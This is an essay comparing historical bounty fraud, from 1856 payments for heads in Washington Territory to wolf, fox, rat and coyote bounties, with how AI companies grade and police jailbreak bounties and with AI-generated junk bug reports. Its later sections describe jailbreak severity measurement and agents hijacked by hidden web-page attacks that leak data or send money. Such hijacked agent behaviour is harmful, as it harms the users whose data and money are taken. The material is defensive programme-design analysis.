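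A head is better evidence of identity than a scalp because someone may recognise the face. Settlers knew Leschi, so Patkanim could hardly have passed off a stranger's head as Leschi's. The head of a lesser-known leader from across the mountains would have been much harder to identify, especially after a slow journey by water.

The army took more care to identify a man called Tenaskut, whom a sentry shot near the Puyallup River on February 29. In a letter printed by the Washington National Guard, Major Gilmore Hays told Stevens that the wounded man had given his name and that a Native guide and several settlers had recognised him. Hays therefore had evidence besides the man's own word that he was the war leader described in the letter. But the soldiers killed him without a trial, so nobody tested the accusations against him.

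Paying for living prisoners would have allowed officials to check more. In 1849 the government had offered blankets for the people responsible for killing an American named Wallace at Fort Nisqually, a trading post. The Historic Pacific Highway reproduces the chief justice's accounts, which list a reward of eighty blankets, worth $480, and $1,899.54 for the trial of six Snoqualmie men. Meany writes that the court convicted and hanged two of them, including Patkanim's brother. The trial may not have been fair, but the court did not convict the other four. If the reward had been for heads, all six would have died before anyone heard the evidence. But the trial cost almost four times as much as the reward, which may help explain why a territory short of money did not repeat this approach during a war.

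White officials could not reliably tell friends from enemies even when they were alive. Late in 1855, an army lieutenant reported that Patkanim was stalking his troops, and the acting governor asked the Decatur's captain to shackle the Snoqualmie in Seattle. Arthur Denny, one of the town's founders, persuaded the captain to wait. Patkanim then arrived with his family and a gift of game, and the captain accepted that he was friendly. The government soon hired the Snoqualmie, but it might have imprisoned them if Denny had not intervened.

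Mistakes also happened in battles where nobody was paid by the head. After a fight in the Grande Ronde valley in July 1856, the volunteers' commander admitted that his men had mistaken four or five women for men in the dust and smoke and killed them. He denied a report from the other side that most of the dead were women and children. His letter is in the official correspondence that Stevens put before the legislature in *Message of the Governor of Washington Territory*. A payment for each head would have given the volunteers a reason not to look closely at whom they were killing.

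### How strong is the evidence of abuse?

The most serious accusations against Patkanim come from Bill Speidel's 1978 popular history of Doc Maynard, another of Seattle's founders. Speidel thought suspiciously many heads had been passed off as chiefs' heads, and that many had probably belonged to slaves Patkanim had taken in raids on other tribes. Some retellings add that the Territorial Auditor stopped the payments.

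Patkanim had a motive to call dead men chiefs, since doing so quadrupled the payment. It was also unclear who counted as a chief. Meany reports that four chiefs signed for the tribes around the Sound at the treaty council in January 1855, followed by 78 sub-chiefs. If a sub-chief's head qualified for the eighty-dollar payment, Patkanim could often have claimed the higher rate without lying. Phelps does not say how the authorities decided who was a chief.

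The accusation about slaves is plausible too. Tribes around the Sound raided each other for slaves, and the trader in charge of Fort Nisqually suspected that the Snoqualmie had come there in 1849 to seize women and children. This shows that Patkanim could have had slaves to kill, but it doesn't show that he killed any.

Some of Patkanim's actions in February 1856 count against the idea that he would sell any head he could get. He released all the Snoqualmie prisoners, but they were his own people and he had other reasons to spare them. He also released one of the Klickitat. After the fight at White River, he said that only one of the eight dead was a chief, and he brought back two heads when he could have looked for easier victims to make up the number. These facts come mostly from Patkanim or people on his side, so they are weak evidence in his favour.

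The sources do not agree on the rank of the dead. Access Genealogy's *Patkanim, Snoqualmie Indian Chief* says Patkanim brought the heads of "two alleged hostile chiefs" to Olympia to prove his loyalty. Bancroft's narrative calls the hanged men emissaries and gives no rank for the two killed at White River. Suppose one in eight of the dead was a chief, as Patkanim reported after that fight. Four heads chosen at random would then include at least two chiefs about 8% of the time. That is unusual but not enough to show fraud, though fifteen chiefs among twenty heads would be much harder to explain. The two emissaries were also probably more likely than most to be leaders, because they were trusted to recruit allies.

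The total number of heads and the number that earned the higher rate are both unknown. The two rates come from Phelps, who published his account 25 years later. He worked from a journal but was not always careful with figures. He says the Decatur left Honolulu around June 23 and reached Port Townsend on July 19, after 75 days at sea. He is a good witness to what came aboard his own ship, but a weaker one to an agreement that other people made. Bancroft's narrative supports him on the main point, that Olympia was to pay for heads.

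Stevens told the Secretary of War on February 19 that his Native allies had "struck two decisive blows", but he did not mention heads or payments in the letter. The payments would have been easy to miss in the territory's accounts. By November the quartermaster had issued about $960,000 in promissory notes for the volunteers, and the $320 in payments was about 0.03 percent of that.

The best evidence would be the record that officials in Olympia were supposed to make when the heads arrived. It might show how many there were, what rank officials gave each person and perhaps who had vouched for that rank. An order or rejected voucher from the auditor could settle whether he stopped the payments. The Washington State Library's *Newspaper Subject Search* also lists two articles about Patkanim in the *Pioneer and Democrat*, from February 8 and 15, which may contain complaints. It is fair to say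 that the authorities paid for heads under a system that made fraud easy, but without further evidence of this kind, the sale of slaves' heads and the auditor's intervention remain unproven.

### Old wolves and young wolves

Wolf laws also set different prices for different kinds of wolf, usually based on a difference that an official could see. The Maryland General Assembly's 1751 act for Frederick County paid twenty shillings for a wolf older than three months and fifteen for a younger one. The justice who received the head, not the claimant, had to judge the animal's age and write "Old Wolf" or "Young Wolf" on the certificate.

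A wolf's head provides some evidence of the animal's age, since a young pup has a small skull and milk teeth. The justice would have had trouble judging the age of a wolf of about three months, but a mistake cost only five shillings. He had to judge the age correctly the first time, because the court that later approved the payment saw only his certificate.

| Payment | Higher rate | Lower rate | Ratio | Could an official see the difference? |
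|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frederick County, Maryland, 1751 | 20 shillings for an old wolf | 15 shillings for a young wolf | 1.3 | Usually, from the head |
| Iowa, 1892 | $5 for an adult wolf | $2 for a pup | 2.5 | Usually, from the whole skin |
| Texas, around 1900 | $5 for a wolf | 50 cents for a coyote | 10 | Often, with some knowledge of both animals |
| Washington Territory, 1856 | $80 for a chief | $20 for anyone else | 4 | Only by recognising the person |

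A claimant gains more from a false label when the price difference is large and the official cannot see the truth. On both counts, Maryland's wolf bounty was much safer than Washington Territory's payments for heads. If an official believed a false claim with probability q, overstating a wolf's age in Frederick County, Maryland, gained the claimant an average of 5q shillings, at most a third of the lower rate. In Washington Territory, calling an ordinary person a chief gained an average of 60q dollars, up to three times the lower rate, and q was probably higher because an official could not tell a person's rank from their face.

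### How AI companies grade severity

Like a person's rank, and unlike a wolf's age, the severity of a jailbreak can't be determined just by examining the evidence submitted for a bounty, because severity depends on what an attacker could already do without the jailbreak.

Anthropic's draft scale tries to measure this directly. Other programmes mostly set conditions for payment and decide the amount later. OpenAI's announcement of its public safety bounty has no severity levels. OpenAI applies the 50% rule to hijacked agents, asks for evidence of "plausible and material harm" when an agent does something else harmful, and requires forbidden actions on its own website to happen "at scale". Reliability, size of harm and number of repetitions are all reasonable things to measure, but they don't give a checker a single scale for comparing two reports.

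OpenAI may also pay for flaws outside its list if they create a direct path to user harm and the company can take a specific step to fix them. The second condition concerns the report's usefulness rather than the flaw's severity, so a dangerous weakness that nobody knows how to fix might fail it. It would be clearer to grade severity first, then decide separately whether the report deserves extra money for suggesting a repair.

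Claimants have a reason to overstate severity when a higher grade pays more, but they may also do it by honest mistake. Someone who has spent a month getting a model to explain something it was supposed to refuse will naturally think the explanation is important, and may not have checked whether a cheaper model gives it when simply asked.

Companies have reasons to understate a jailbreak's severity. A lower grade saves money and is less embarrassing. It may also help a company avoid government restrictions like the ones on Fable 5. Losing a model for even a few weeks would cost far more than any bounty.

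In 1856 the payer, Governor Stevens, had the opposite incentive because he wanted to show the Secretary of War that his campaign was working. He counted among his "decisive blows" a fight from which Patkanim had to withdraw after ten hours because he had run out of ammunition. Stevens would have been glad to hear that the dead were chiefs. When the claimant and the payer both benefit from a high grade, neither is likely to question it, so the checker needs measurements that do not depend on what either of them says.

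### Measuring how much a jailbreak helps

The most important measurement is uplift, or how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could do with the best tools otherwise available, including other companies' models. Comparing the jailbroken model only with the same model's refusals would make almost every jailbreak look serious.

Computers can do most of the checking for hacking jailbreaks. Suppose the checker sets up 50 practice systems with known flaws, and the jailbroken model breaks into 30 of them. If the best freely available model breaks into 27, the jailbreak has added three, however alarming the claimant's transcript looks. If that model breaks into only four, the jailbreak has added 26 and deserves a high grade.

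In biology and chemistry, the checker may need to run a trial with people. Two groups try a harmless task that requires similar skills, one with ordinary tools and the other with the jailbroken model as well. If six of twenty people succeed without the model and thirteen of twenty succeed with it, the estimated uplift is 35 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6 to 64 points. With eighty people in each group and the same success rates, it would be about 20 to 50.

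A study like this takes weeks and costs far more than most bounties, so it makes sense only for reports that could earn the highest grade. It is more useful if the company runs it once for each model. If people with an unguarded version of the model do no better at a task than people without it, no jailbreak of that model is likely to help them with that task.

The comparison also needs a fixed date. Otherwise a company could lower the grade by waiting for other models to improve. It seems fairest to base the payment on a comparison with the tools available when the company received the report. Engineers can use a second grade that uses current tools to decide how urgently to fix the weakness.

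### Measuring breadth and ease of reuse

A claimant may call a jailbreak universal after trying it on a few similar questions. The checker can test how widely it works by drawing new questions at random from several subjects after the report arrives. If the method works on 16 of 20, its true success rate on such questions is probably between 56% and 94%, which is an imprecise estimate but far better than the claimant's label.

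The checker should report results for each subject as well as the total. Suppose a test has ten chemistry questions and ten hacking questions, and two methods each work on ten of the twenty. One works on all the chemistry questions and none of the hacking questions, so it is reliable but narrow. The other works on five of each, so it is broader but less reliable. Both have the same average, but an attacker interested in chemistry would much prefer the first.

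Ease of reuse means how easily other people can make the method work. A claimant with months of practice may adjust each prompt without noticing how much skill this takes. The company can give the written method to three testers who have not seen it, assign each a new question, and record how long they take and what they have to change. If all three succeed within ten minutes, a criminal who found the method on a forum probably could too. If only the claimant can use it, the danger is smaller for now, although the claimant could teach someone or write better instructions.

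The testers should work with the company's usual monitoring switched on. A method that gets one answer before the company suspends the account is much less useful to an attacker than one that gets hundreds. Testers can easily count the answers a method gets before suspension, and the count reflects the effect of safeguards that act after the model has replied.

With hijacked agents, the number of people exposed and the harm to each matter more than the range of questions. Suppose a thousand people's agents visit web pages that hide two attacks. The first works 60% of the time and reveals the title of the user's next meeting, so it leaks 600 titles. The second works 5% of the time and sends the attacker $500, so it steals $25,000 from fifty people. A grade based on reliability would wrongly rank the first attack as more severe, so the checker should look at what the agent was able to do and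 whether the user had to approve it.

### Turning the measurements into a grade

The company still has to combine these measurements. Suppose it scores a jailbreak's uplift from zero to three, and its breadth and ease of reuse from one to three each. Adding the scores would give six points to a broad, easily reused jailbreak that provides no uplift (0 + 3 + 3), the same as one with a moderate score on everything (2 + 2 + 2). Multiplying them gives zero for the first and eight for the second, which makes more sense because a jailbreak without uplift does little harm however many people use it.

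Multiplying the scores can also rank jailbreaks wrongly. A difficult, narrow jailbreak that gives a great deal of help with one terrible weapon scores only three (3 × 1 × 1), while a broad, easy one that gives slight help scores nine (1 × 3 × 3). The company could fix this by putting any jailbreak with the maximum uplift score in the top grade. Any formula requires a judgement about which harms matter most, but the company can make that judgement before it knows whose report will benefit.

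Large jumps in price make small measurement errors expensive. In 1856, the payment for a chief's head was four times that for an ordinary person's. If a company used the same ratio and paid $5,000 for one grade of report and $20,000 for the next, a claimant just below the line could gain $15,000 by arguing for the higher grade. If it paid $1,000 a point instead, each disputed point would be worth $1,000, and the company would also have less to gain by marking a report down.

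The claimant's description can still help the checker decide what to test first. Someone who has worked with a method for weeks may know that it is most dangerous in a subject the checker would not think to test. But some good researchers describe their findings modestly, so the checker should give every working report a quick uplift test before deciding which ones can wait. If the test shows a more severe problem than the claimant suggested, the company should raise the grade and pay the difference without being asked.

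## Detecting imported, farmed and withheld claims

An official can identify a wolf's scalp correctly, find no sign that anyone has already paid for it, and still pay for a wolf that never came near the county's sheep. The scalp looks much the same whether the claimant killed a local wolf last week, bought it from another state, or spared the wolf's mother so that she would have more pups.

### Wolves from somewhere else

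New York's legislators were slow to deal with imports. The Legal Genealogist's *The bounty laws* quotes a 1715 act that promised four shillings and sixpence to any inhabitant of Orange County who killed a wolf and took its head to a justice. The act did not restrict where the wolf was killed. In 1762 the legislators raised the reward for a grown wolf to thirty shillings, which gave people much more reason to bring in wolves from outside the county. Two years later they required claimants to swear that they lived in the county and had killed the animal there.

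A claimant gains by moving a scalp if the bounty at home is lower, doesn't exist, or has already been collected on that scalp. According to Waller and Errington, most people who did this in Iowa worked alone, but syndicates could also use local residents as "fronts" to file claims for imported animals. An oath of residence doesn't stop such a syndicate, because the person swearing it really does live in the county. Waller and Errington add that wolf and coyote scalps had several times been traded briskly across the continent.

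Other claimants had not killed anything. Truck drivers passing through Iowa often claimed bounties there for foxes they had found dead on the road, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. A reader of The Legal Genealogist's article remembered that as a boy in Bosque County, Texas, he went out at sunrise after busy weekend nights and cut the ears and tails off dead animals to claim bounties. The county paid about fifteen dollars for a coyote, although the bounty had not caused the animal's death.

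An auditor could have asked which farm the animal died on and checked with the farmer. That would have been a lot of trouble for a two-dollar bounty on one fox, but reasonable when someone brought in fifty foxes.

### Inferring fraud from totals

Waller and Errington knew of only a few cases of large-scale fraud in Iowa. They inferred other fraud from gaps in the laws, well-known tricks and payments that seemed out of proportion to the number of animals.

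In 1937 Iowa began paying a statewide bounty of ten cents per starling. In 1938 Johnson County's officials refused to keep paying after people had handed in far more starlings than the officials thought the county contained. The following year the legislature let counties decide whether to pay for starlings and cut the rate to five cents.

Starlings breed and fly in from elsewhere, so people could honestly kill more in a year than were in the county on any one day. A total that is too high also doesn't show how people cheated, for example by bringing starlings from the next county or handing in parts of some other bird. But if the claims were far above any sensible estimate, officials had good reason to think something was wrong.

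The evidence about foxes is weaker. Iowa began paying two dollars per fox in 1951, and by 1955 the counties were spending $117,000 a year, enough for 58,500 foxes. In 1957 the average county paid $1,013. Thirteen of the more southern counties each paid over $1,200, and Wapello County paid almost three times the average, enough for nearly 1,500 foxes. In 1959 several counties near the Missouri line paid between $1,300 and $3,000.

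Waller and Errington thought people were bringing in foxes from outside, but they allowed that southern Iowa might be better habitat. They doubted that habitat was the whole explanation because a county's payments could double or triple, or fall by as much, while payments in neighboring counties stayed the same. Habitat rarely changes that quickly, and a good year for foxes would probably not stop at the county line.

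Still, a few energetic trappers or a new auditor who asked fewer questions might have caused some of these swings. The $1,200 figure is only 18% above the average, so it would be useful to know how many northern counties also exceeded it. Wapello is one county north of the border, so its high total does not fit the simplest version of the theory, in which people drove foxes over the border to the nearest courthouse.

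A better test would use the dates on which counties stopped paying. Appanoose County, on the Missouri line, stopped in 1959, and Wayne County, to the west, soon did the same. By early 1961 Lucas County, just north of Wayne, was refusing claims because it was short of money. Hunters in those counties had a reason to take their foxes to a neighbouring county that still paid, and officials suspected that they were doing so. If claims in the neighbouring counties jumped within a few months, habitat could hardly be the cause.

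Totals are most useful for deciding where to investigate. When Johnson County stopped paying for starlings, people who had honestly shot them there lost the bounty along with the cheats.

### Wolf-farming

The 1799 oath in the Northwest Territory was an early attempt to stop hunters from maintaining the supply of wolves. Claimants had to swear that they had killed a wild wolf and had not spared a female "with a design of encreasing the breed". Whiteley notes that many later bounty laws also tried to prevent fraud, including by people who kept wolves breeding to keep collecting bounties.

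The oath was almost impossible to check. A justice could examine a wolf the hunter had killed, but not one left alive. Even if a neighbour had seen the hunter walk away from a female wolf, the hunter could say it had been too far off to shoot.

By the early twentieth century, professional hunters in Iowa could see that they were putting themselves out of work. Waller and Errington report that wolf-farming, in which hunters left enough wolves alive to breed, became common. In 1913 the legislature responded by setting the highest wolf bounties in the state's history, $20 for an adult and $4 for a pup.

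Suppose a female has six pups a year. A hunter who takes each litter but spares her earns $24 a year, whereas killing her earns $20 once. But someone else may kill her first. If the hunter has a chance s of finding her again next year with a new litter, sparing her is worth s × ($20 + $24). That exceeds the $20 for killing her today when s is above 20/44, or about 45%. The threshold is the same for a hunter who plans to keep taking litters for many years.

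The same calculation for other laws, again assuming six pups, shows how the incentive changed:

| Law | Adult | Pup | Sparing the female pays if the chance of finding her again is above | Extra bounty for raising a pup to adult age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwest Territory, 1799 | $1.25 | $0.50 | 29% | $0.75 |
| Iowa, soon after 1858 | $1 | $1 | 14% | None |
| Iowa, 1892 | $5 | $2 | 29% | $3 |
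| Iowa, 1913 | $20 | $4 | 45% | $16 |
| Iowa, 1919 | $10 | $4 | 29% | $6 |

The 1913 law made sparing a female somewhat less attractive, because it raised the adult rate more than the pup rate. But it also made another kind of farming much more profitable. Waller and Errington report that nineteenth-century hunters often raised captured pups until they were old enough to earn the adult rate. Under the 1913 law, a hunter who did this with six pups could have collected $120 instead of $24, less the cost of feeding them.

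No pair of bounty rates for adults and pups solves both problems. If adults and pups earn the same, a hunter has little reason to raise pups but a strong reason to spare their mother. Paying more for adults gives the hunter less reason to spare the mother but more reason to raise the pups. Legislators tried to stop people raising pups by setting time limits on claims, but these depended on the claimant's word about when the wolf had been caught or killed.

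An auditor could have learned more by keeping a record for each hunter and questioning anyone who brought in litters every spring but never an adult female. The whole skins that Iowa required from 1892 would often have shown the animal's sex, another advantage over the scalps that auditors preferred.

### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in India

The best-known case of farming animals for a bounty is probably that of cobras in colonial India, but the evidence is much better for rats in colonial Vietnam. In *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018), Vann, a historian, describes finding a file of about a hundred sheets in a French archive. The sheets listed how many rats were killed each day in parts of Hanoi in the spring and summer of 1902. French officials feared that rats would bring plague from China, so they offered a small bounty to anyone who killed one.

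Officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked only for the tails. The daily count rose from a few hundred to a peak of more than 20,000. After about three months, the authorities noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then found that people in the suburbs were farming rats and that others were bringing them in from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam). In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Franceschini gives Vann's explanation that people cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

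A tail was poor proof of a kill because a rat can live without it. Whole rats, or their heads, would have proved the animals were dead, although people could still have farmed them. The daily counts alone don't show that anyone farmed rats. Vann spent years piecing the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records.

In the usual version of the cobra story, the British in Delhi offered a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when the government found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and finds little historical evidence for it.

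Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the rumour of cobra breeding to other parts of India. In 1872 the government of Madras offered two annas for each venomous snake. People killed more than 1.25 million in a year, at a cost of £15,728. The government then halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper report of September 1873 mentioned an allegation that people had been breeding cobras, but the writer doubted that they needed to, since there was so much wild land where they could catch them.

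Other figures from the time support the writer. An official who ran the rewards in Bangalore estimated that there were about a thousand cobras per square mile there. At that density, 1,250 square miles, a tiny part of the Madras Presidency, would hold 1.25 million cobras. The estimate may well have been far too high, but even a tenth of that density would have left plenty of snakes to catch.

In 1877 the government of Bombay argued against higher rewards because people might breed snakes to claim them, but it cited no cases. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether this was happening. The naturalists thought it highly improbable and said that cobras had never been known to breed in captivity. They suggested that the rumour came from people who collected snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and so worth a reward.

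In 1891 Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government of India, also rejected the idea, arguing that snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay. His argument is weaker if a newly hatched snake earned the same reward as a full-grown one. The naturalists had also mentioned people who might keep a pregnant viper for a while to claim the reward on her young, so some claimants were probably doing something close to farming on a small scale.

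The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation and no prosecution for one. It is a conservation group and plainly dislikes the story, but it quotes documents that others can check. The rats are a better example of farming for a bounty.

### Utah's coyotes

Utah uses modern records to check claims under its current coyote bounty for imported animals. The state began paying $50 a coyote in 2012 to protect young mule deer. Claims reached a record 11,505 in 2017, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Want to get cash for killing a coyote?* (2018), and officials in all five of the wildlife agency's regions had found people trying to claim for coyotes from other states.

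In one case, prosecutors charged a couple with fraud over 237 scalps, for which the state had paid $11,850. According to the charges, other people had killed 95 of the coyotes in Nevada, and only 24 of the 237 had died where and when the couple reported. Investigators compared the claim forms with phone and work records, which placed the claimant at home or at work at the time of the supposed kill for 118 of the coyotes. One claimant had been working at a school during a third of the hunts she reported. The couple were awaiting their court dates when the Tribune published its article.

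A false location does not prove that the animal came from another state. The agency's biologists found that some hunters lied about where they had killed a coyote only to keep a good hunting spot secret. Utah now protects the location data from public disclosure, which gives hunters with valid claims less reason to lie.

Hunters who report a kill through the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' app must keep their phone's location switched on, and the app records where they photographed the coyote. They may claim only for coyotes they killed themselves and must hand over the lower jaw, which the agency keeps to prevent a second payment. Someone could still drive a dead coyote over the border from Nevada and photograph it in Utah, but they would have to do this soon after the kill, and they would leave a record that investigators could compare with their phone's movements.

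The bounty now also depends on where the coyote was killed. Burky (2026) reported in *Utah increases coyote bounty in effort to bolster mule deer numbers statewide* that Utah has doubled the bounty to $100 in mule deer habitat. The change makes sense because killing a coyote far from any deer does little to help the programme. But it also lets a hunter gain $50 by carrying a dead coyote a short way across the habitat boundary.

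The Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *Utah's Predator Control Program Summary* (2025) reports that the state paid $227,250 for 4,422 coyotes in the year to June 2025. The sum matches the published rates exactly. At $50 each, 4,422 coyotes comes to $221,100, and the 123 that qualified for the new rate added $6,150.

The agency notes that claims were considerably higher before it introduced measures against fraud in 2019. The total is more than 60% below the 2017 record, but the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources (2024) offered two other explanations for the drop. Hunters were seeing fewer coyotes, perhaps because there was less small prey, and the extra paperwork had put some people off. Since the total also falls when honest hunters give up because of the app, the drop alone doesn't show that most of the earlier claims were false.

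The 2025 figures are also a reason to be cautious about the method that Waller and Errington used for foxes. The four counties with the most coyotes, Tooele, San Juan, Iron and Juab, all border another state and together account for about 42% of the total. A pattern like this looked suspicious in Iowa, but most of the Utah records include a location and a photograph, and the most likely explanation is that these are large, thinly populated counties with a lot of coyotes.

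Utah's records provide a rough check for farming too. Of 2,830 coyotes with usable records, 47% were female, so there is no sign that hunters in general are sparing females. A few hunters could be doing so without changing the statewide percentage much. Only about fourteen of the 462 claimants (3%) brought in more than fifty coyotes, so the agency could look at each of their records separately.

Some Utah hunters kept coyotes in the freezer for two or three years and then handed them all in at once, which made it hard for biologists to tell how many coyotes were dying each year. The agency now requires hunters to submit a coyote within a year of killing it. It limited the new $100 rate to coyotes killed on or after April 1, 2025, so hunters couldn't claim it for coyotes they had already frozen.

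### Splitting a jailbreak into several reports

A claimant can get several payments for one jailbreak by splitting it into separate claims. The published rules of some programmes make this possible, although the examples here are hypothetical.

Suppose a company pays $5,000 for each new weakness. A claimant finds a method that works on five subjects and files five reports, each with a differently worded prompt for one subject. If the checker groups reports by cause without error, the claimant earns $5,000. If the checker catches each of the four duplicates only 80% of the time, the claimant can expect $5,000 + 4 × 0.2 × $5,000, or $9,000, so splitting still pays unless it costs the claimant something.

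The company could remove the temptation by paying more for the whole method than the parts are likely to earn, perhaps $10,000 in this case. OpenAI's single-prompt rule and Anthropic's shift of money towards universal jailbreaks have a similar effect.

A researcher can honestly file several narrow reports. They might find on Monday that a method works for chemistry, report it at once, and discover on Thursday that it also works for biology. The company wants the first report on Monday, so it should let people extend an earlier report and pay them the difference. That way, a researcher who reports early earns as much as one who waits until the whole method is ready.

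### Holding a jailbreak until the price rises

OpenAI doubled its top biology reward in July 2026, so someone who had found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in May could have earned an extra $25,000 by withholding it until then. OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone did.

A claimant who waits risks losing the reward, because someone else may report the same jailbreak or the company may fix it by chance. If there is a 20% chance of this each month, the jailbreak has a 64% chance (0.8²) of still earning a reward after two months. A claimant who knew that the reward would double from $25,000 to $50,000 could then expect $32,000 by waiting. After four months, the chance falls to about 41% and the expected reward to about $20,500, which is less than the claimant could get now. A claimant who only hoped for an increase would have even less reason to wait.

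Competition discourages withholding, particularly when only the first valid report wins. A small private programme has fewer competitors, so it may need other rules. Withholding matters more for jailbreaks than for coyotes, because a coyote in a freezer can no longer kill fawns, while a withheld jailbreak still works and a criminal may find it in the meantime.

The best remedy may be to copy Utah and pay the rate that applied on the day the claimant's prompt first worked. Account logs usually record that date. If the prompt first worked in May, the claimant gets the May rate, even if they report it in July. A company could also require claimants to report within, say, fourteen days of the first success.

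Claimants could get round both rules by developing a jailbreak on another account, or on another company's model, and trying it on the right account only when they were ready to claim. Iowa's time limits had the same weakness. The rules would still stop people who had not planned ahead, which probably includes most people who delay a report.

Deadlines can also be unfair to honest claimants. When Utah ran out of money and suspended its bounty, the one-year limit kept running. The Utah Division of Wildlife Resources later said it could not pay for coyotes whose year had run out during the suspension. A company that temporarily stops accepting reports should extend its deadlines by the length of the pause.

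A researcher might also save a jailbreak for the next model, because companies often open a new bounty when they release a model. A company can discourage this by accepting reports between programmes and paying the usual rate for them.

### Success on the wrong model

The closest thing to an imported wolf is a jailbreak that worked on a model or setting outside the programme. The claimant may have used an older version or reached the model through an app that lacks some of the safeguards. Anthropic says something like this happened with some of the Fable 5 screenshots.

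This kind of claim is much easier to check than a Missouri fox turned in for an Iowa bounty, because a company can run the prompt again on the right model, while an auditor could not repeat the kill. If the prompt works on that model, it makes little difference where the claimant first tried it. If it doesn't, the report is outside the programme, but the company should still read it in case the other model needs fixing.

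### Insiders

An insider has better opportunities to cheat than anyone outside the company. An engineer could weaken a safeguard and tell a friend how to get past it, or pass on a flaw already recorded in the company's files. Waller and Errington suspected that county officials helped claimants commit some of Iowa's larger bounty frauds, perhaps by forging the paperwork.

In July 2022 the software bounty platform HackerOne disclosed that an employee had taken reports of flaws from its system and sent them to the affected customers under another name, hoping to collect further bounties. A customer became suspicious of one report, and HackerOne used its access records to identify the employee. No public evidence shows that anyone has planted a jailbreak, but an engineer with the right access could probably do so by changing a few settings.

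A company should bar its current and recent employees and contractors, and their families, from claiming bounties. It should apply the same rule to people who work for the platform that handles the reports. An insider could still claim through a friend, so the company also needs to record who opens each report and who changes each safeguard.

Before paying a large reward, the checker can look up when the weakness first appeared and who made the change that caused it. A report that arrives an hour after the change, from someone whose logs contain no failed attempts, deserves a closer look, but it doesn't prove anything. Anthropic once made an innocent mistake when connecting a classifier to its model, and a skilled researcher might have found it on the first try.

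### How many jailbreaks to expect

Johnson County's officials had some idea of how many starlings lived there. An AI company has no count of its jailbreaks, but it can roughly estimate the number with a method biologists use for wild animals. Suppose the company's own testers find 30 separate weaknesses and outside claimants, working independently, find 40. If 12 weaknesses are on both lists, the testers found 12 of the claimants' 40, or 30%. If the testers also found about 30% of all the weaknesses, there are about 100 in total (30 / 0.3).

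The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, since both groups will tend to find the easy ones. It also goes out of date whenever the company changes the model. Even so, if claimants then reported 300 supposedly separate weaknesses in the same version, the company would have good reason to suspect that people were splitting single weaknesses into several claims.

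The company can do the same for individual claimants, as Utah could with the fourteen or so people who bring in the most coyotes. If most people file one or two valid reports a year and someone files thirty, that person may be splitting one finding into several reports, getting help from an insider, or just very good at finding jailbreaks. The checker can test whether the thirty reports have the same cause and ask to see the notes the claimant made while developing them. A high total justifies this extra work, but the company should deny payment only for the reports in which it finds something wrong.

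## Deterring invented reports

An Iowan who wanted a bounty for an invented wolf still needed a dead animal, usually a dog, for each claim. Inventing a software flaw used to take some effort too, because the claimant had to know enough about the program to write a report an engineer would take seriously. A language model can now write that report in seconds. Hackaday's *The cURL project drops bug bounties due to AI slop* (2026) describes a collection of reports that looked alarming and seemed to include clear attacks, but none described a real vulnerability when a knowledgeable developer examined them.

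Checking a report still takes much longer than writing one. If an engineer needs 40 minutes to establish that a report is nonsense, someone who sends in 100 of them in an afternoon uses up about 67 hours of the engineer's time.

Many of these claimants probably believe what a chatbot has told them, and a penalty does little to deter people who think their claims are true.

### How curl ended its bounty

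The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and much else. The project began paying bounties through HackerOne in 2019. Its leader, Daniel Stenberg, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that the bounty paid a little over $100,000 for reports of 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, about $1,150 each.

For several years, more than 15% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. In July of that year, Stenberg estimated on daniel.haxx.se (2025) that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop", or obvious machine-written junk. Most of the other invalid reports looked human-written, though he suspected that AI had misled many of their writers. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*.

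Stenberg ended the bounty on January 31, hoping to remove the incentive to make things up. He also moved flaw reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but moved it back on March 1, still without rewards. He complained, among other things, that curl could not publish invalid reports on GitHub and mark them as invalid. He wanted to publish them mainly for openness. Publishing them also lets other projects see who sends in nonsense.

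The number of reports fell at first and then rose well above its old level. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg reported in April that the share of reports that were confirmed had recovered to about 15 or 16%. By the autumn, he considered invented reports practically gone.

Money may have attracted some of curl's false reports, but AI models were improving around the time curl stopped paying, and that probably explains a good deal of the recovery. In March, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said of the reports his own project received, "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched", according to Sidechannels. Maintainers of dozens of other projects told Stenberg much the same. HackerOne had also compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found no similar surge in their reports.

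The good reports then became a burden too. Stenberg was soon receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026) reports that curl stopped taking security reports from July 1 to August 3 so that its maintainers could rest. Since late October, curl has asked people to report minor flaws in public, where volunteers can help check them.

### HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Google

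*AI bug bounty in 2026* reports that submissions to HackerOne rose 76% in the year to March 2026, while the share describing real vulnerabilities stayed at 25%. The number of valid reports therefore also rose 76%, so the figures don't support the article's claim that the increase was almost entirely noise. For every 100 reports HackerOne received before, it now receives 176, of which 44 are valid instead of 25. Its staff also have 132 invalid reports to reject instead of 75.

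Bugcrowd, a rival platform, noticed the change later than curl did. Its founder, Casey Ellis, said in TechCrunch's *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties* that Bugcrowd was getting 500 more submissions a week but had not yet seen a significant spike in low-quality ones. Then, in three weeks of March 2026, its submissions more than quadrupled and most were false, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. HackerOne has responded by using AI agents to help validate reports. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against dismissing reports just because AI helped write them, since many recent ones were better than before.

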